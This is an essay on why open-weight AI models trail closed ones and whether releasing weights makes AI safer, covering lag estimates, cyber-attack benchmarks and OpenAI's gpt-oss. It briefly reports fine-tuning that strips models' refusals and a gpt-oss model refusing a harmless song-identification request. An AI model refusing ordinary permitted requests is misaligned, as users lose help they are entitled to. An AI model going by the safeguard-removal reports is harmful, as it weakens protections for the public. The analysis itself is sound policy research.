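# Why open AI models may trail closed ones, and whether openness makes AI safer

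## What open release means and what it changes for a developer

After training a model, an AI developer can keep it private and sell access to it, or publish it so that anyone can download a copy. Anthropic and OpenAI in the United States sell access to their strongest models, while Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI in China publish many of theirs. One argument about publishing is that it forces a developer to make ethical choices about data and content that a private developer can avoid, and that those choices weaken its model. Another is that publishing still makes AI safer in the long run. Judging these arguments requires some vocabulary and attention to what a company has actually published when it calls a model open.

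### Weights, training data, fine-tuning and safeguards

A language model is a very large mathematical function. It takes in text as numbers and returns a probability for each possible next piece of text. Its output depends on its weights, which CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, defines as the numerical parameters that a model learns during training and that turn its inputs into outputs. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro, released in autumn 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights and uses about 104 billion at a time, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). Stored at one byte each, they would fill a 2.8-terabyte file. Anyone with that file, a fairly short program to do the arithmetic and enough hardware can run the model. The file does not list the texts that the model learned from.

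The text a model learns from is its training data. *Risks and Opportunities of Open-Source Generative AI* (Eiras, Petrov and colleagues, 2024) divides training into three stages. In pre-training, the model learns grammar and general knowledge from trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words), mostly text that developers scrape from the internet and hardly curate. The second stage uses a much smaller set of better examples. In the third, alignment, the developer adjusts the model to human preferences. One common method is to train a second model to predict which answers people prefer, then reward the first model for answers that the second scores highly. Chatbots learn to refuse certain requests largely in the later stages.

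Fine-tuning, broadly defined, is any further training of a finished model. It takes far less computing power than pre-training, and companies do it routinely. Moonshot AI made K3.1 Pro by giving its earlier Kimi K3 a great deal of extra training, according to the *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*. Outsiders who have the weights can also fine-tune a model for their own purposes. A law firm might train it on contracts, and someone else might train it on examples of harmful requests being answered until it stops refusing them.

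A safeguard is any measure meant to stop a model from helping with harm. A person who downloads a model's weights gets only the safeguards built into them. These come from training the model to refuse and from data filtering, in which the developer removes dangerous material before training so that the model has less chance to learn it. The download doesn't include safeguards that the developer operates separately, such as programs on its servers that screen requests and answers, limits on who may open an account, and staff searches of the logs for abuse.

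### Closed, open-weight and fully open models

People can use a closed model, such as Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, only through its developer's service. Customers send text to a server and receive text back, through either an app or an API, which lets other programs make the same requests, but they never hold the model's weights. CSET notes that the developer of a closed model forbids, mediates or oversees any fine-tuning.

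An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. Moonshot AI released Kimi K3.1 Pro to customers through its apps and API on 23 October 2026 and promised the weights by 4 November. Willison (2026), a programmer who tries out new models, described it that day as "not yet open weights" in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*. On 5 November, TechNode reported that the weights were on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models. K3.1 Pro was therefore closed for about two weeks, then became open-weight without any change to its design.

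A fully open model comes with its training data and code as well as its weights. The newest is Olmicro, a set of five small models from Ai2, an American nonprofit research institute. According to Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro*, dated 30 November 2026, the institute published the weights, the data, the training code, the evaluation results and 1,707 checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved partway through training. The largest Olmicro model has 2.7 billion parameters, about a thousandth as many as Kimi. Ai2's Olmo 3.1 is bigger, at 32 billion. Ai2's *Olmo 3* also names Stanford's Marin and the Swiss model Apertus as fully open models.

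Many releases fall between these classes. In the lecture *Open Language Models*, Lambert (2026), a researcher who helped build the Olmo models, treats openness as a spectrum. The prime example is Nvidia's Nemotron models, because Nvidia publishes much of their training data but not all of it. Licences also differ in what they allow. DeepSeek uses the MIT licence, which permits nearly anything, while Moonshot AI's licence for Kimi K3 requires companies that sell access to the model to seek a separate agreement above a $20 million threshold. Courts have not yet tested many of these conditions.

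### What counts as open source

Companies often call a model "open source" when they have published only the weights. The Open Source Initiative, the nonprofit that maintains the standard definition of open-source software, has a separate definition for AI that requires much more. People must be free to use the system for any purpose, study it, modify it and share it. To make those freedoms usable, the developer must publish the weights, the complete code for training and running the system, and "data information" detailed enough for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system.

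Data information describes the training data but need not include all of it. A developer that trained on patient records may withhold them if it describes them thoroughly, though it must share whatever data it lawfully can. Some critics want all the data published because they think anything less undermines reproducibility and security. The Open Source Initiative's *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions* replies that such a rule would confine open-source AI to a tiny niche of models trained only on open data. A model can therefore meet the definition without being fully open in the sense used above.

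The best-known releases fail even this looser standard. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), a survey by the maker of the Firefox browser, checked sixteen notable open releases in August 2026 and found that none supplied the data recipe that the definition requires. Mozilla confusingly prints the ten criteria of the older software definition beside this count, although the data requirement comes from the AI definition. When volunteers tried out the AI definition, five models or model families passed, including Ai2's OLMo and EleutherAI's Pythia, while Meta's Llama 2 and Mistral's Mixtral failed. The Open Source Initiative says that these results are not certifications. In its introduction, Mozilla also praises a Swiss national model that was released with its weights, data and training code.

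Half of the ten most-used models in Mozilla's data carry a licence approved by the Open Source Initiative, but the initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* (2026) points out that this does not make them open-source AI.

When people compare "open" with "closed" models, the open ones are nearly always open-weight, and the developers of both kinds have usually kept their training data private. Any pressure to make ethical choices that comes from outsiders reading the data therefore falls mainly on the few developers who publish it.

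### What changes on the day of release

Moonshot AI could have switched off Kimi K3.1 Pro until early November 2026, when it released the weights. It can still close its own service, but it cannot delete the copies that other people have made. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review by an international group of experts, states that nobody can recall weights after release. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) observes that if a closed model turns out to be dangerous, its developer can patch or withdraw it. The developer of an open-weight model can publish a corrected version, but according to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), the fix works only where downstream developers choose to adopt it, and the people a safety fix is aimed at have the least reason to do so. Testing before release therefore matters more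 for an open-weight model than for a closed one, whose developer can still fix a mistake for everyone after release.

The filters on a developer's servers don't apply to downloaded copies of a model. Suppose someone asks a model for help breaking into a company's network. If the model is closed, the request passes through the developer's machines, where a screening program may catch it. A downloaded copy runs on the user's own hardware and sends the developer nothing. Businesses that build on open-weight models can install their own filters, but an attacker has no reason to. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* argues that developers have to set their margin of safety differently for open-weight models because these safeguards outside the model are largely gone.

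The developer also loses control over fine-tuning. Developers had built more than 170,000 models on Alibaba's Qwen family by the end of November 2026, according to 凤凰网科技's *Hugging Face报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI，性能落后闭源模型2至5个月* (2026), a Chinese news report on Hugging Face's autumn survey. Most of these are presumably harmless adaptations, but *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* counts thousands of open-weight text models that people have fine-tuned to disable safeguards. Even well-meant fine-tuning on ordinary data can accidentally weaken a model's refusals. How much fine-tuning a safeguard can withstand is a separate research question.

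Anyone may download K3.1 Pro, but its 2.8 trillion parameters will not fit on a laptop. Mozilla compared the best models for each level of hardware on a general index of ability. It found that the best model that runs on a single server scores ten points below the top score, and the best that runs on one graphics processor scores twenty-three points below. Users with the money to rent cloud machines can avoid much of this gap.

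The developer also loses the ability to monitor how people use the model. A company that runs a closed model can keep a record of requests, notice that one account keeps asking about the same software flaw, and close the account. It gets no such record from copies running on other people's hardware. Many people publish their modified versions on Hugging Face and similar sites, which CSET says helps oversight, but private use leaves no trace there. Nobody can simply count how often people misuse open-weight models, which weakens the evidence on both sides of the safety debate. A shortage of known cases is therefore weaker evidence that misuse is rare than it would be for a closed service.

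Open release lets outsiders study the model properly. They can usually do little with a closed model except send it prompts, and the developer may change or retire it during their experiment. With the weights, they can examine the model's internal activity, alter parts of it, and rerun the identical version years later. They can also measure a bias, but with weights alone they will often have to guess its source. Researchers can learn more if the developer also publishes checkpoints and training data. Olmicro's checkpoints let them find the stage of training at which an ability first appears, and Ai2 built Olmo 3 so that users can trace the model's behaviour back to its training data. Publishing the data also exposes the developer, since authors can search it for their own books.

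*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) repeats a list by Kapoor and colleagues of five properties that distinguish open-weight models. Users gain broader access, more room to customise, and the ability to run and adapt the model locally. The developer can neither withdraw the model nor monitor its use. A developer cannot offer these benefits without giving up this control, because a public download that gives researchers a permanent, private, modifiable copy gives one to everyone else too.

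### Two questions that need separate answers

Openness reduces performance if the same company, with the same chips, money and staff, would have built a better model had it meant to keep it private. Whether openness makes AI safer depends on how it affects everyone else, which means comparing a world where the developer publishes the model with one where it doesn't.

Moonshot AI removed material related to cyberattacks from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training data because it was going to publish the model's weights. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the released version solved 81% of the tasks on the company's in-house test of exploiting real software flaws, while a version trained with that material solved 90.5%. Openness therefore reduced performance in one skill that most customers will never miss. But on a general coding test, the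 released model scored 65.7%, close to the 66.4% scored by Claude Opus 5.5.

We can't tell from this whether the release made anyone safer. The published model still solves more than twice as many of the hacking tasks as Kimi K3, which solved 33.3%. But DeepSeek's open-weight V4.1-Flash scored 85.7% on the same test, so attackers could already download something at least as capable. Safety depends on the release's marginal risk, the harm it adds beyond what existing models and tools already allow, and a score alone doesn't measure that. A general lag behind closed models wouldn't settle the question either. If open-weight developers trail because they have fewer chips, the lag isn't evidence about ethics, and a model that trails can still do damage.

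Knowing exactly how far open-weight models trail closed ones would not settle whether openness makes AI safer. A larger lag makes it more likely that a closed model already has whatever ability a new open release contains, which seems to make the release less dangerous. But filters and account checks restrict use of the closed model, and the downloaded model does not have them. The release can therefore give attackers an ability they could not use before, even if a closed model already had it.

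## How far open language models trail closed ones

The 2026 estimates of the lag range from about two to eight months. They differ partly because open-weight models come closer to the best closed ones in some skills than in others, and partly because researchers choose different tests, different dates to count from, and different rules for how close two scores must be to count as equal.

### Measuring a lag

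Researchers usually combine many benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test tasks, into an index that gives each model a single score. Plotting the best closed score and the best open-weight score over time then gives two rising lines. The vertical distance between them on a given day is the gap in points. The horizontal distance is the lag, which is the number of days since a closed model first reached the best open-weight model's current score.

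*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures this horizontal distance on an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis that puts models from different years on one scale. The open-weight model Kimi K3.1 Pro scores 337 on it. The first closed model to reach that level was Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, at the start of September 2026. Moonshot AI published Kimi's weights on 4 November, so Kimi was 64 days behind at release. On 3 December no open-weight model had yet beaten Kimi's score, so the gap had grown to 93 days. The 64-day gap would be 52 days if measured to 23 October, when Moonshot began selling access to K3.1 Pro.

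The lag therefore drops when a better open-weight model comes out, then grows by one day each day until the next one. If the successor to K3.1 Pro arrived 100 days after it, the lag would start at 64 days, reach 164 just before the new release, and average 114 over the period. The same data would thus give a lag of about two months if measured only on release days, or nearly four months if averaged over every day.

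Claude Fable 5.2 led the closed models on 3 December with a score of 368, 31 points above Kimi. Its release immediately widened the gap in points but did not change Kimi's lag, which depends only on when a closed model first reached Kimi's score of 337. Nobody can know how long open-weight developers will take to reach 368 until one of them does.

### General ability

Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on AI progress, combines results from many benchmarks into the Epoch Capabilities Index. Using this index, it estimated in October 2025 that open models had trailed closed ones by an average of 3.5 months since January 2023, with a 90% confidence interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months. The average gap in scores was 7 points, with an interval of 0 to 14, on a scale where OpenAI's GPT-5 scores 150. The lag varied widely. DeepSeek-V2 took about 14 months to match GPT-4, but in the summer of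 2024 Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1 405B was level with the best closed model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, until OpenAI released o1-mini that September.

Epoch AI repeated the exercise for 1 January to 28 May 2026 and found an average lag of four months and a gap of 8 points, with an interval from 7 to 11. Eight points is about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch calls this slightly larger than the earlier result, but it's weak evidence that the lag is growing, because four months is well within the earlier interval and the method changed. The first study averaged over scores and the second over days.

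The rule for ties affects the estimated lag more than the extra month does. Scores on the index are uncertain, so Epoch randomly resamples its benchmark results many times and recalculates every model's score each time. An open-weight model counts as having caught up with a closed one if it scores higher in at least 5% of the resamples, which is a generous threshold. When Epoch instead required the open-weight model's main score to be strictly higher, the average lag rose from four months to six.

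A rough calculation supports the longer figure. Epoch AI also found that the best score on the index has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, an 8-point gap is about seven months. Mozilla reported that the gap had narrowed to 5 points by 1 September 2026, which would be a little over four months. Claude Fable 5.2 then set a record of 174, which Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) describe in *The Epoch Brief* as above the earlier trend for reasoning models.

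Some analysts distrust any index that covers several years. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, written for the research firm SemiAnalysis, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) argue that every benchmark is useful only for a limited time, because developers work on it until most models do well and it can no longer be used to distinguish them. They therefore split the history into three eras, chose tests typical of each, and measured how long open-weight models took to match the closed model that began the era.

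In the first era, Llama 2 70B scored 39.9 against 75.7 for GPT-3.5 Turbo, and no open-weight model passed that score until Llama 3.1 405B in July 2024. The second era began in September 2024 with o1-preview, OpenAI's first model trained to reason at length before answering. DeepSeek's R1 started 12.1 points behind, and an updated R1 closed that gap 8.5 months after o1-preview came out. The third is the era of agents, models that carry out long tasks using a computer. In this era, Kimi K2.6 passed Claude Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months.

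Cloutier and colleagues conclude that the catch-up time halves with each era. Three data points are weak evidence for that trend, and the last one depends on which model marks the start of the era. GPT-5.2 came out within weeks of Opus 4.5 and did better on the same tests, and open-weight models took six months to pass it. Starting the era with GPT-5.2 instead of Opus 4.5 changes the last drop from nearly half to less than a third. Epoch's averages don't show a halving either.

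Mozilla estimated the lag from models' time horizons instead of an index of scores, using data from METR, a research nonprofit. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured in hours of a skilled person's work. Claude Opus 4.6's horizon is about twelve hours. In Mozilla's fit, the closed models' horizon is 1.74 times the open-weight models' and doubles every 5.5 months. A ratio of 1.74 is 0.8 of a doubling, so the open-weight models lag by 0.8 times 5.5 months, or 4.4 months.

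Mozilla describes the calculation as a simplified reproduction, and another of its outputs, that the open-weight horizon doubles every 3.9 months, is hard to believe. If both rates held, open-weight models would catch up in about eleven months and then pull ahead. Raschka's release-day lags do not shrink steadily. They were 71 days for Llama 3.1 405B in 2024, 130 for DeepSeek-R1 in early 2025, 95 for Kimi K3 in the summer of 2026 and 64 for K3.1 Pro.

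### Where the lag is short and where it is long

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body, tests Chinese open-weight models against American closed ones. It assigns each model an ability θ and each benchmark task a difficulty δ. The chance that a model solves a task is 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ)), so a model whose ability equals a task's difficulty solves it half the time. CAISI finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results, giving equal weight to each field.

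In May 2026 CAISI estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind, level with GPT-5. On its scale GPT-5.5 stood 460 points higher, which means roughly fourteen times the odds of solving a given task. Two months later, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) placed that model, from the Chinese developer Z.ai, level with GPT-5.2 of December 2025. GLM-5.2 came out in June 2026, so it was about six months behind. The individual scores, in percent, vary far more than the overall figure suggests:

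| Test | Task | GLM-5.2 (open-weight) | GPT-5.5 (closed) | Claude Mythos Preview (closed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OTIS AIME 2025 | Advanced school mathematics | 98.6 | 100.0 | 99.5 |
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science questions | 91.4 | 95.5 | 92.9 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Fixing reported software faults | 75.3 | 81.0 | 89.6 |
| PortBench | Rewriting a program in another language | 41.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
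| CTF Archive Diamond | Hacking puzzles | 39.3 | 70.5 | 65.6 |
| ExploitBench | Building attacks on a browser component | 21.4 | 40.7 | 57.2 |

Open and closed models score nearly the same in mathematics, but mostly because the test is too easy to separate them, since no model can score above 100%. The gaps are wide on long tasks in which the model has to plan, run programs and recover from its mistakes.

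Computer security is the field that governments have measured most closely. For *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave models 70 short tasks, ranging from ones a data analyst might manage to ones that need an expert. GLM-5.2 did about as well on these as the best models of four months earlier. AISI also tested models on simulated company networks, where they had to carry out a whole attack by themselves. The attack on the main network takes 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. GLM-5.2 got as far in this attack as Claude Opus 4.5, a model nearly seven months older.

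AISI therefore estimates an overall lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. It treats the network result as weaker evidence because it has fewer networks than short tasks. AISI also can't tell whether a model that stalls halfway through an attack lacks the hacking skill for the next step or has lost track of a long plan.

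Two later results fit the same range. In October 2026, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* applied Epoch's method to security benchmarks and found that GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model on them, was six to seven months behind. In December 2026, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* reported that Kimi had matched Mythos 5, a closed model released that June, on three new and better-defended networks. Moonshot published Kimi's weights about five months after Mythos 5 came out, and AISI judges that the gap has "broadly held".

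K3.1 Pro was about two months behind at release on a general index and about five months behind at attacking networks. Part of the difference may be deliberate, because Moonshot left hacking material out of Kimi's training data. That can't be the whole explanation, because the earlier Kimi K3 and the GLM models also trailed in security. In the joint UK AISI / CAISI test in July, K3 reached step 17 of the 32-step attack on average, while the best American models reached step 28.5. On ExploitBench, K3 achieved the most serious result, running its own code on the target, in none of the 41 cases, while the best closed models achieved it in 20.

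Open-weight models trail by a similar length of time in visual reasoning. Epoch AI built a test from 60 photographs of three pieces of IKEA furniture being assembled. According to its page *Open-weight models*, AI scores on the test rose from 28% to 80% in the ten months before September 2026, and open-weight models trailed by about seven months. Scores rose by an average of 5.2 percentage points a month, so if the climb was steady, a seven-month lag meant a gap of about 36 points. The same lag would produce a much smaller gap in a skill that improves slowly.

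In a few areas, open-weight models matched or beat closed ones. Mozilla reports that Kimi K3 entered in first place in a public contest where developers vote on website code without knowing which model wrote it. On a test of work in a computer terminal, K3 scored 88.3 and the closed GPT-5.6 Sol scored 88.8. But on a test of professional office work, Claude Fable 5 led K3 by 92 Elo points, which under the usual formula means Fable would win about 63% of direct comparisons. Open-weight models had even more trouble with very long documents. When asked to find several facts scattered through a million tokens of text, the closed Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded 89% of the time and the open-weight DeepSeek V4 Pro 41%. Most of the scores in Mozilla's comparison of K3 with closed models come from the companies that developed the models.

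### What biases the estimates

All these comparisons use closed models that the public can buy, or at least that outsiders can test. Epoch points out that the leading closed developers do not always release their strongest models, and Raschka adds that they may have reached a given score in private earlier. Cloutier and colleagues report that OpenAI waited 218 days after training GPT-4 to release it. If Anthropic finished Claude Mythos in mid-February 2026, as they suppose, it waited 114 days before releasing Fable. A lag counted from the end of training could therefore be months longer than the published one, though by less than the full 114 days, because open-weight developers also take some time to publish a finished model.

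The lag also looks shorter than it is when developers tune their models to well-known benchmarks. DeepSeek's own results put V4 Pro about two months behind, while CAISI's put it eight months behind. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2 between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 at coding, but the model did significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench, which CAISI keeps private. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that, by Z.ai's figures, GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% at finding known security flaws, beating Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and trailed only those two at exploiting them. Epoch, however, found the same model half a year behind.

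Another possible reason for these differences, besides tuning, is that developers choose to publish flattering results. DeepSeek V4 Pro also did badly on CAISI's hacking puzzles, which are public, scoring 32% against 71% for GPT-5.5. CAISI fixed its set of tests before seeing any results, which makes its estimate of an eight-month lag more credible than DeepSeek's estimate of two months, even if nobody trained on the answers. Cloutier and colleagues ran into a similar problem with their own index. Kimi K3 scores above Fable 5 on it, but they still prefer Fable for their daily work, partly because of the software Anthropic has built around it.

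Other errors make open-weight models look worse than they are. A model's score depends on the instructions it gets, how long it may work and which tools it can use, and testers don't always find the best setup. CAISI used a prompt from Z.ai for its mathematics tests and found that scores were 5 to 10% lower without it. AISI made no special effort to get the most out of open-weight models and says it probably underestimates them slightly. New models may also be missing from the data. In October 2025 Epoch had too few results to score some recent open-weight releases, and it warned that the current gap probably looked larger than it was.

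In its ability tests, CAISI also used versions of the American models with the developers' outer safeguards switched off. That is the right comparison for measuring what a model can do, but it overstates what an ordinary customer gets from the closed models, particularly in security, where those safeguards block many requests.

On balance, the errors probably make the published lag too short. AISI says it underestimates the lag only slightly, but changing the tie rule alone moved Epoch's figure by two months. CAISI's partly private tests gave a lag of six to eight months, compared with three or four on public indices. For the first half of 2026, about six months is a better guess at the general lag than Epoch's headline figure of four. No one has yet published a comparable test of K3.1 Pro's general ability on private benchmarks, so its 64-day lag should also be treated as a likely underestimate.

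### The American and Chinese leaders

Nearly all the open-weight models that come close to the closed ones are Chinese. The best American one in Raschka's comparison is Ergo, whose weights Amazon published on 1 December 2026. Ergo scores 323, a score Claude Fable 5 had reached 175 days earlier. By 3 December, Ergo was 177 days behind, while Kimi, the leading Chinese model, was 93 days behind. Raschka therefore puts the best American open-weight model about three months behind the best Chinese one.

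American open-weight models were once ahead of Chinese ones. Llama 3.1 405B, an American model, matched the closed models in 2024. By the summer of 2025, Alibaba's open-weight Qwen3 scored higher on Epoch's index than OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, 145.8 to 140.8. The two were released within two weeks of each other. Their uncertainty intervals overlap, so this difference is less certain than the one between Kimi and Ergo.

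Amazon and Moonshot both publish their weights, so publishing alone cannot explain the 84-day gap between Kimi and Ergo. That gap is almost as long as Kimi's entire lag behind the closed models, which matters for the argument that openness makes models perform worse.

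## The argument that open release forces ethical choices that cost performance

Openness can't be the whole reason that open-weight models trail closed ones, but it could be part of it. The argument that openness forces ethical choices that reduce performance has two versions. One is that publishing the weights forces these choices, which would apply to every open-weight model. The other is that publishing the training data forces them, which would apply only to fully open models.

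### From published weights to a weaker model

1. Once the weights are public, the developer cannot screen the model's answers, correct every copy or shut out a user.
2. Anyone can fine-tune the model until it stops refusing harmful requests.
3. A developer who wants to prevent harm must therefore keep risky material out of the training data, or train the model to be more cautious than a closed one.
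4. Some of the risky material also teaches useful skills and facts, and a more cautious model turns down more harmless requests.
5. A closed developer can train on the same material and block harmful answers on its own servers.
6. Therefore an open-weight model performs worse than the closed model that the same developer would have built.

OpenAI accepts the first two premises. Its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes two open-weight language models released that August. In it, the company warns that determined attackers could fine-tune the models to bypass their refusals, and that it could then neither add protections nor revoke access. OpenAI does not say that its precautions made the models worse.

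The AI newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *OpenAI's GPT-OSS Is Already Old News* (2025) that the developer of an open-weight model has to make it safer to begin with, because attackers can do more to it. In Mowshowitz's view, the developer can either accept defences that annoy ordinary users or give up on defending the model, and Mowshowitz thinks most open-weight developers give up. One user quoted in the newsletter entered the lyrics of "Gangsta's Paradise" and could not get gpt-oss to name the song.

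Moonshot comes closest to stating the whole argument about its own model. It filtered Kimi K3.1 Pro's training data because the model would be released openly, and it reported that the filtering made the model worse at hacking.

### From published data to a weaker model

1. When a developer publishes its training data, anyone can search it for their own books, photographs or personal details.
2. People who find their work there can sue the developer or embarrass it.
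3. The developer must therefore leave out material that it has no permission to use.
4. Some of that material would have made the model better.
5. Closed rivals can train on the same material unseen.
6. Therefore a fully open model performs worse than a closed one built with the same resources.

Advocates of open data make the first part of this argument. In *What should open source AI aspire to be?*, a webinar talk with Stefan Baack, Kasia Odrozek says that developers once commonly shared large pre-training datasets but now rarely do, because of legal risks and competitive secrecy. Open datasets let outsiders see and contest a developer's choices. Odrozek counts this as a reason to publish and doesn't claim that it weakens models. Whether it does depends on how much the omitted data would improve a model, which researchers have measured by training language models with and without it.

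The third premise is the weak one, because a developer who fears lawsuits can keep the data private and still publish the weights, as most do. The developers of Kimi and DeepSeek have not released their data, so the second route can't explain why their models trail closed ones.

Publishing a model's weights does expose some of its training data, though. Understanding AI's *Meta's Llama 3.1 can recall 42 percent of the first Harry Potter book* describes research on how much text from well-known books an open-weight model can reproduce. Researchers with the weights can calculate how likely the model is to produce each passage word for word, which gives a copyright holder better evidence than a few successful prompts would. Open-weight developers may therefore face some legal pressure even if they never publish their data, but that pressure evidently did not stop Meta from training on Harry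 Potter.

### What OpenAI filtered from gpt-oss, and how well the models did

OpenAI's gpt-oss models are a good test of the first route because the company also sells closed models and has published scores for both. OpenAI released them cautiously. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced the plan in March 2025, and in July the company postponed it indefinitely over security concerns, according to heise online's *OpenAI publishes new open models*. The models came out on 5 August. The larger, gpt-oss-120b, has 117 billion parameters and uses about 5 billion at a time. The smaller, gpt-oss-20b, has 21 billion and uses 3.6 billion.

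OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss* (2025) describes the training data as mostly English text with a focus on science, technology, mathematics, coding and general knowledge. According to the model card, the data contained trillions of tokens, and OpenAI filtered out harmful content, especially hazardous knowledge about biosecurity. It reused the chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear filters it had built for GPT-4o.

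GPT-4o is a closed model, so OpenAI had already chosen to remove this kind of material from a model whose answers it could screen. Any performance lost to the filter can't be attributed to openness unless OpenAI applied it more strictly to the open model, and OpenAI doesn't say that it did.

The scores, in percent and all from OpenAI, are uneven. Its small closed model o4-mini is the nearest comparison:

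| Test | Task | gpt-oss-120b | gpt-oss-20b | o4-mini (closed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025, with tools | Competition mathematics | 97.9 | 98.7 | 99.5 |
| MMLU | College-level exam questions | 90.0 | 85.3 | 93.0 |
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science questions | 80.1 | 71.5 | 81.4 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Fixing reported software faults | 62.4 | 60.7 | 68.1 |
| HealthBench | Realistic conversations about health | 57.6 | 42.5 | 50.1 |
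| PersonQA | Facts about people | 29.8 | 15.5 | 35.6 |
| SimpleQA | Short factual questions | 16.8 | 6.7 | 23.4 |

The models took the last two tests without access to the web. On SimpleQA, the open-weight gpt-oss-120b answered 78.2% of the questions wrongly and declined to answer only about 5%. o4-mini, a closed model also from OpenAI, answered 75% wrongly. Both models therefore have weak recall, and openness could explain at most the 6.6-point gap in their accuracy.

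OpenAI says it expected this result because smaller models know less about the world and make up more answers. It hasn't published o4-mini's size, so outsiders can't check whether size explains the difference. One user whom Mowshowitz quotes objected that Gemma 3 27B and Mistral Small 24B, open-weight models of about the same size as gpt-oss-20b, score between 10 and 12 on SimpleQA, compared with 6.7 for gpt-oss-20b. That suggests something besides size affects the scores. The comparison also counts against openness as the cause, because Google and Mistral published those models too.

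The safety filter also does not fit the pattern of scores very well. Removing biosecurity material should hurt biology and medicine first, but gpt-oss-120b beat o4-mini by 7.5 points on health conversations. Users complained about missing knowledge of popular culture, which a weapons filter would not remove. A simpler explanation is that the developer chose to concentrate on science and code, which a closed developer could also have done.

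There is better evidence for the premise about caution. OpenAI found that gpt-oss-120b usually gave safer answers than o4-mini in difficult conversations where users ask for forbidden content. For threats and harassment, 83.2% of its answers passed, against 69.5% for o4-mini. The test contains only requests that a model ought to refuse, so it can't show how many harmless ones gpt-oss also turned down. SpeechMap, which tests whether models comply with sensitive or disallowed requests, gives a hint. VentureBeat reported that gpt-oss-120b complied less than 40% of the time, near the bottom among comparable open models, so most of the others were evidently less cautious.

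### Goedecke's explanation

Sean Goedecke, who works on AI at GitHub, proposed in August 2025 that safety had shaped the whole dataset used to train gpt-oss. *OpenAI's new open-source model is basically Phi-5* compares gpt-oss to Phi, a series of small open-weight models from Microsoft whose development Sébastien Bubeck led. The main idea of Phi was to train on carefully chosen textbooks and synthetic data, meaning text written by other language models. Goedecke says that each Phi model scored impressively on benchmarks and then disappointed people who used it. A developer that generates its own training text can easily make some of it resemble the tests, but a model trained on that text learns a much narrower range of things than one trained on the open web.

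Bubeck left Microsoft for OpenAI at the end of 2024. Goedecke's theory is that OpenAI then made a Phi-style model because it feared what people would do with the weights. Thousands of researchers would try to strip out the refusals, and many hobbyists would fine-tune the model for erotic role-play. OpenAI could quietly fix a mistake in a closed model, but its name would stay attached to an open one forever. Synthetic data let it control everything the model was trained on. It could also accept a model that did well on benchmarks but badly in use, because it makes its money from closed models.

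This would be an example of the whole first route, in which safety fears lead to narrow data and narrow data leads to a weaker model. But most of this is conjecture, and Goedecke says he has no inside knowledge. He said he would "bet" that Bubeck had worked on gpt-oss and that the data was synthetic or heavily filtered. OpenAI does list Bubeck among the contributors, without giving his role. It has confirmed some filtering but has not described the data as synthetic. Goedecke is also guessing that safety fears were the motive.

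Others guessed at different reasons for the same uneven scores. The developer Kyle Corbitt also thought that the data was mostly synthetic, and described models "great at the tasks" they had trained on and bad at everything else. A researcher at Prime Intellect who goes by Kalomaze suspected that OpenAI wanted to avoid copyright trouble, according to VentureBeat. The user who complained about SimpleQA thought that OpenAI had removed popular knowledge to protect ChatGPT from a free competitor. OpenAI has considered open release in commercial terms before. In an October 2022 email that came out in Elon Musk's lawsuit and is reproduced in Willison (2026), Altman told the board that releasing a model about as capable as GPT-3 would discourage others from releasing similar ones. The email concerned an earlier plan, so it doesn't establish why OpenAI built gpt-oss as it did.

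The weights offer some evidence about the training data. Every OpenAI model since GPT-4o uses the same list of about 200,000 tokens, which includes junk phrases from Chinese gambling and pornographic websites. A phrase can be on the list without appearing in a given model's training data. *What GPT-oss leaks about OpenAI's training data* (Finke, 2025) tested whether several models could translate 50 Chinese tokens whose stored values in gpt-oss were unusually large, asking each model four times. A model should fail to translate a token that was absent from its training data. The gpt-oss and GPT-5 models translated some of the tokens, including one for watching explicit videos, and failed on many others.

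Finke concludes that both families trained on phrases from adult websites. The phrases that the models recognised also tended to appear more often on GitHub (rank correlation 0.448). Some GitHub projects contain lists of phrases for moderators to block, so OpenAI may have collected the phrases along with code. Separately, the researcher Jack Morris altered gpt-oss-20b and got it to reproduce passages from three of the six copyrighted books he tried, according to VentureBeat's *This researcher turned OpenAI's open weights model gpt-oss-20b into a non-reasoning base* (2025). OpenAI clearly did not train only on clean synthetic text. These findings fit a mostly synthetic dataset with some code and web pages as well as they fit an ordinary filtered dataset.

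### What has become of OpenAI's open models

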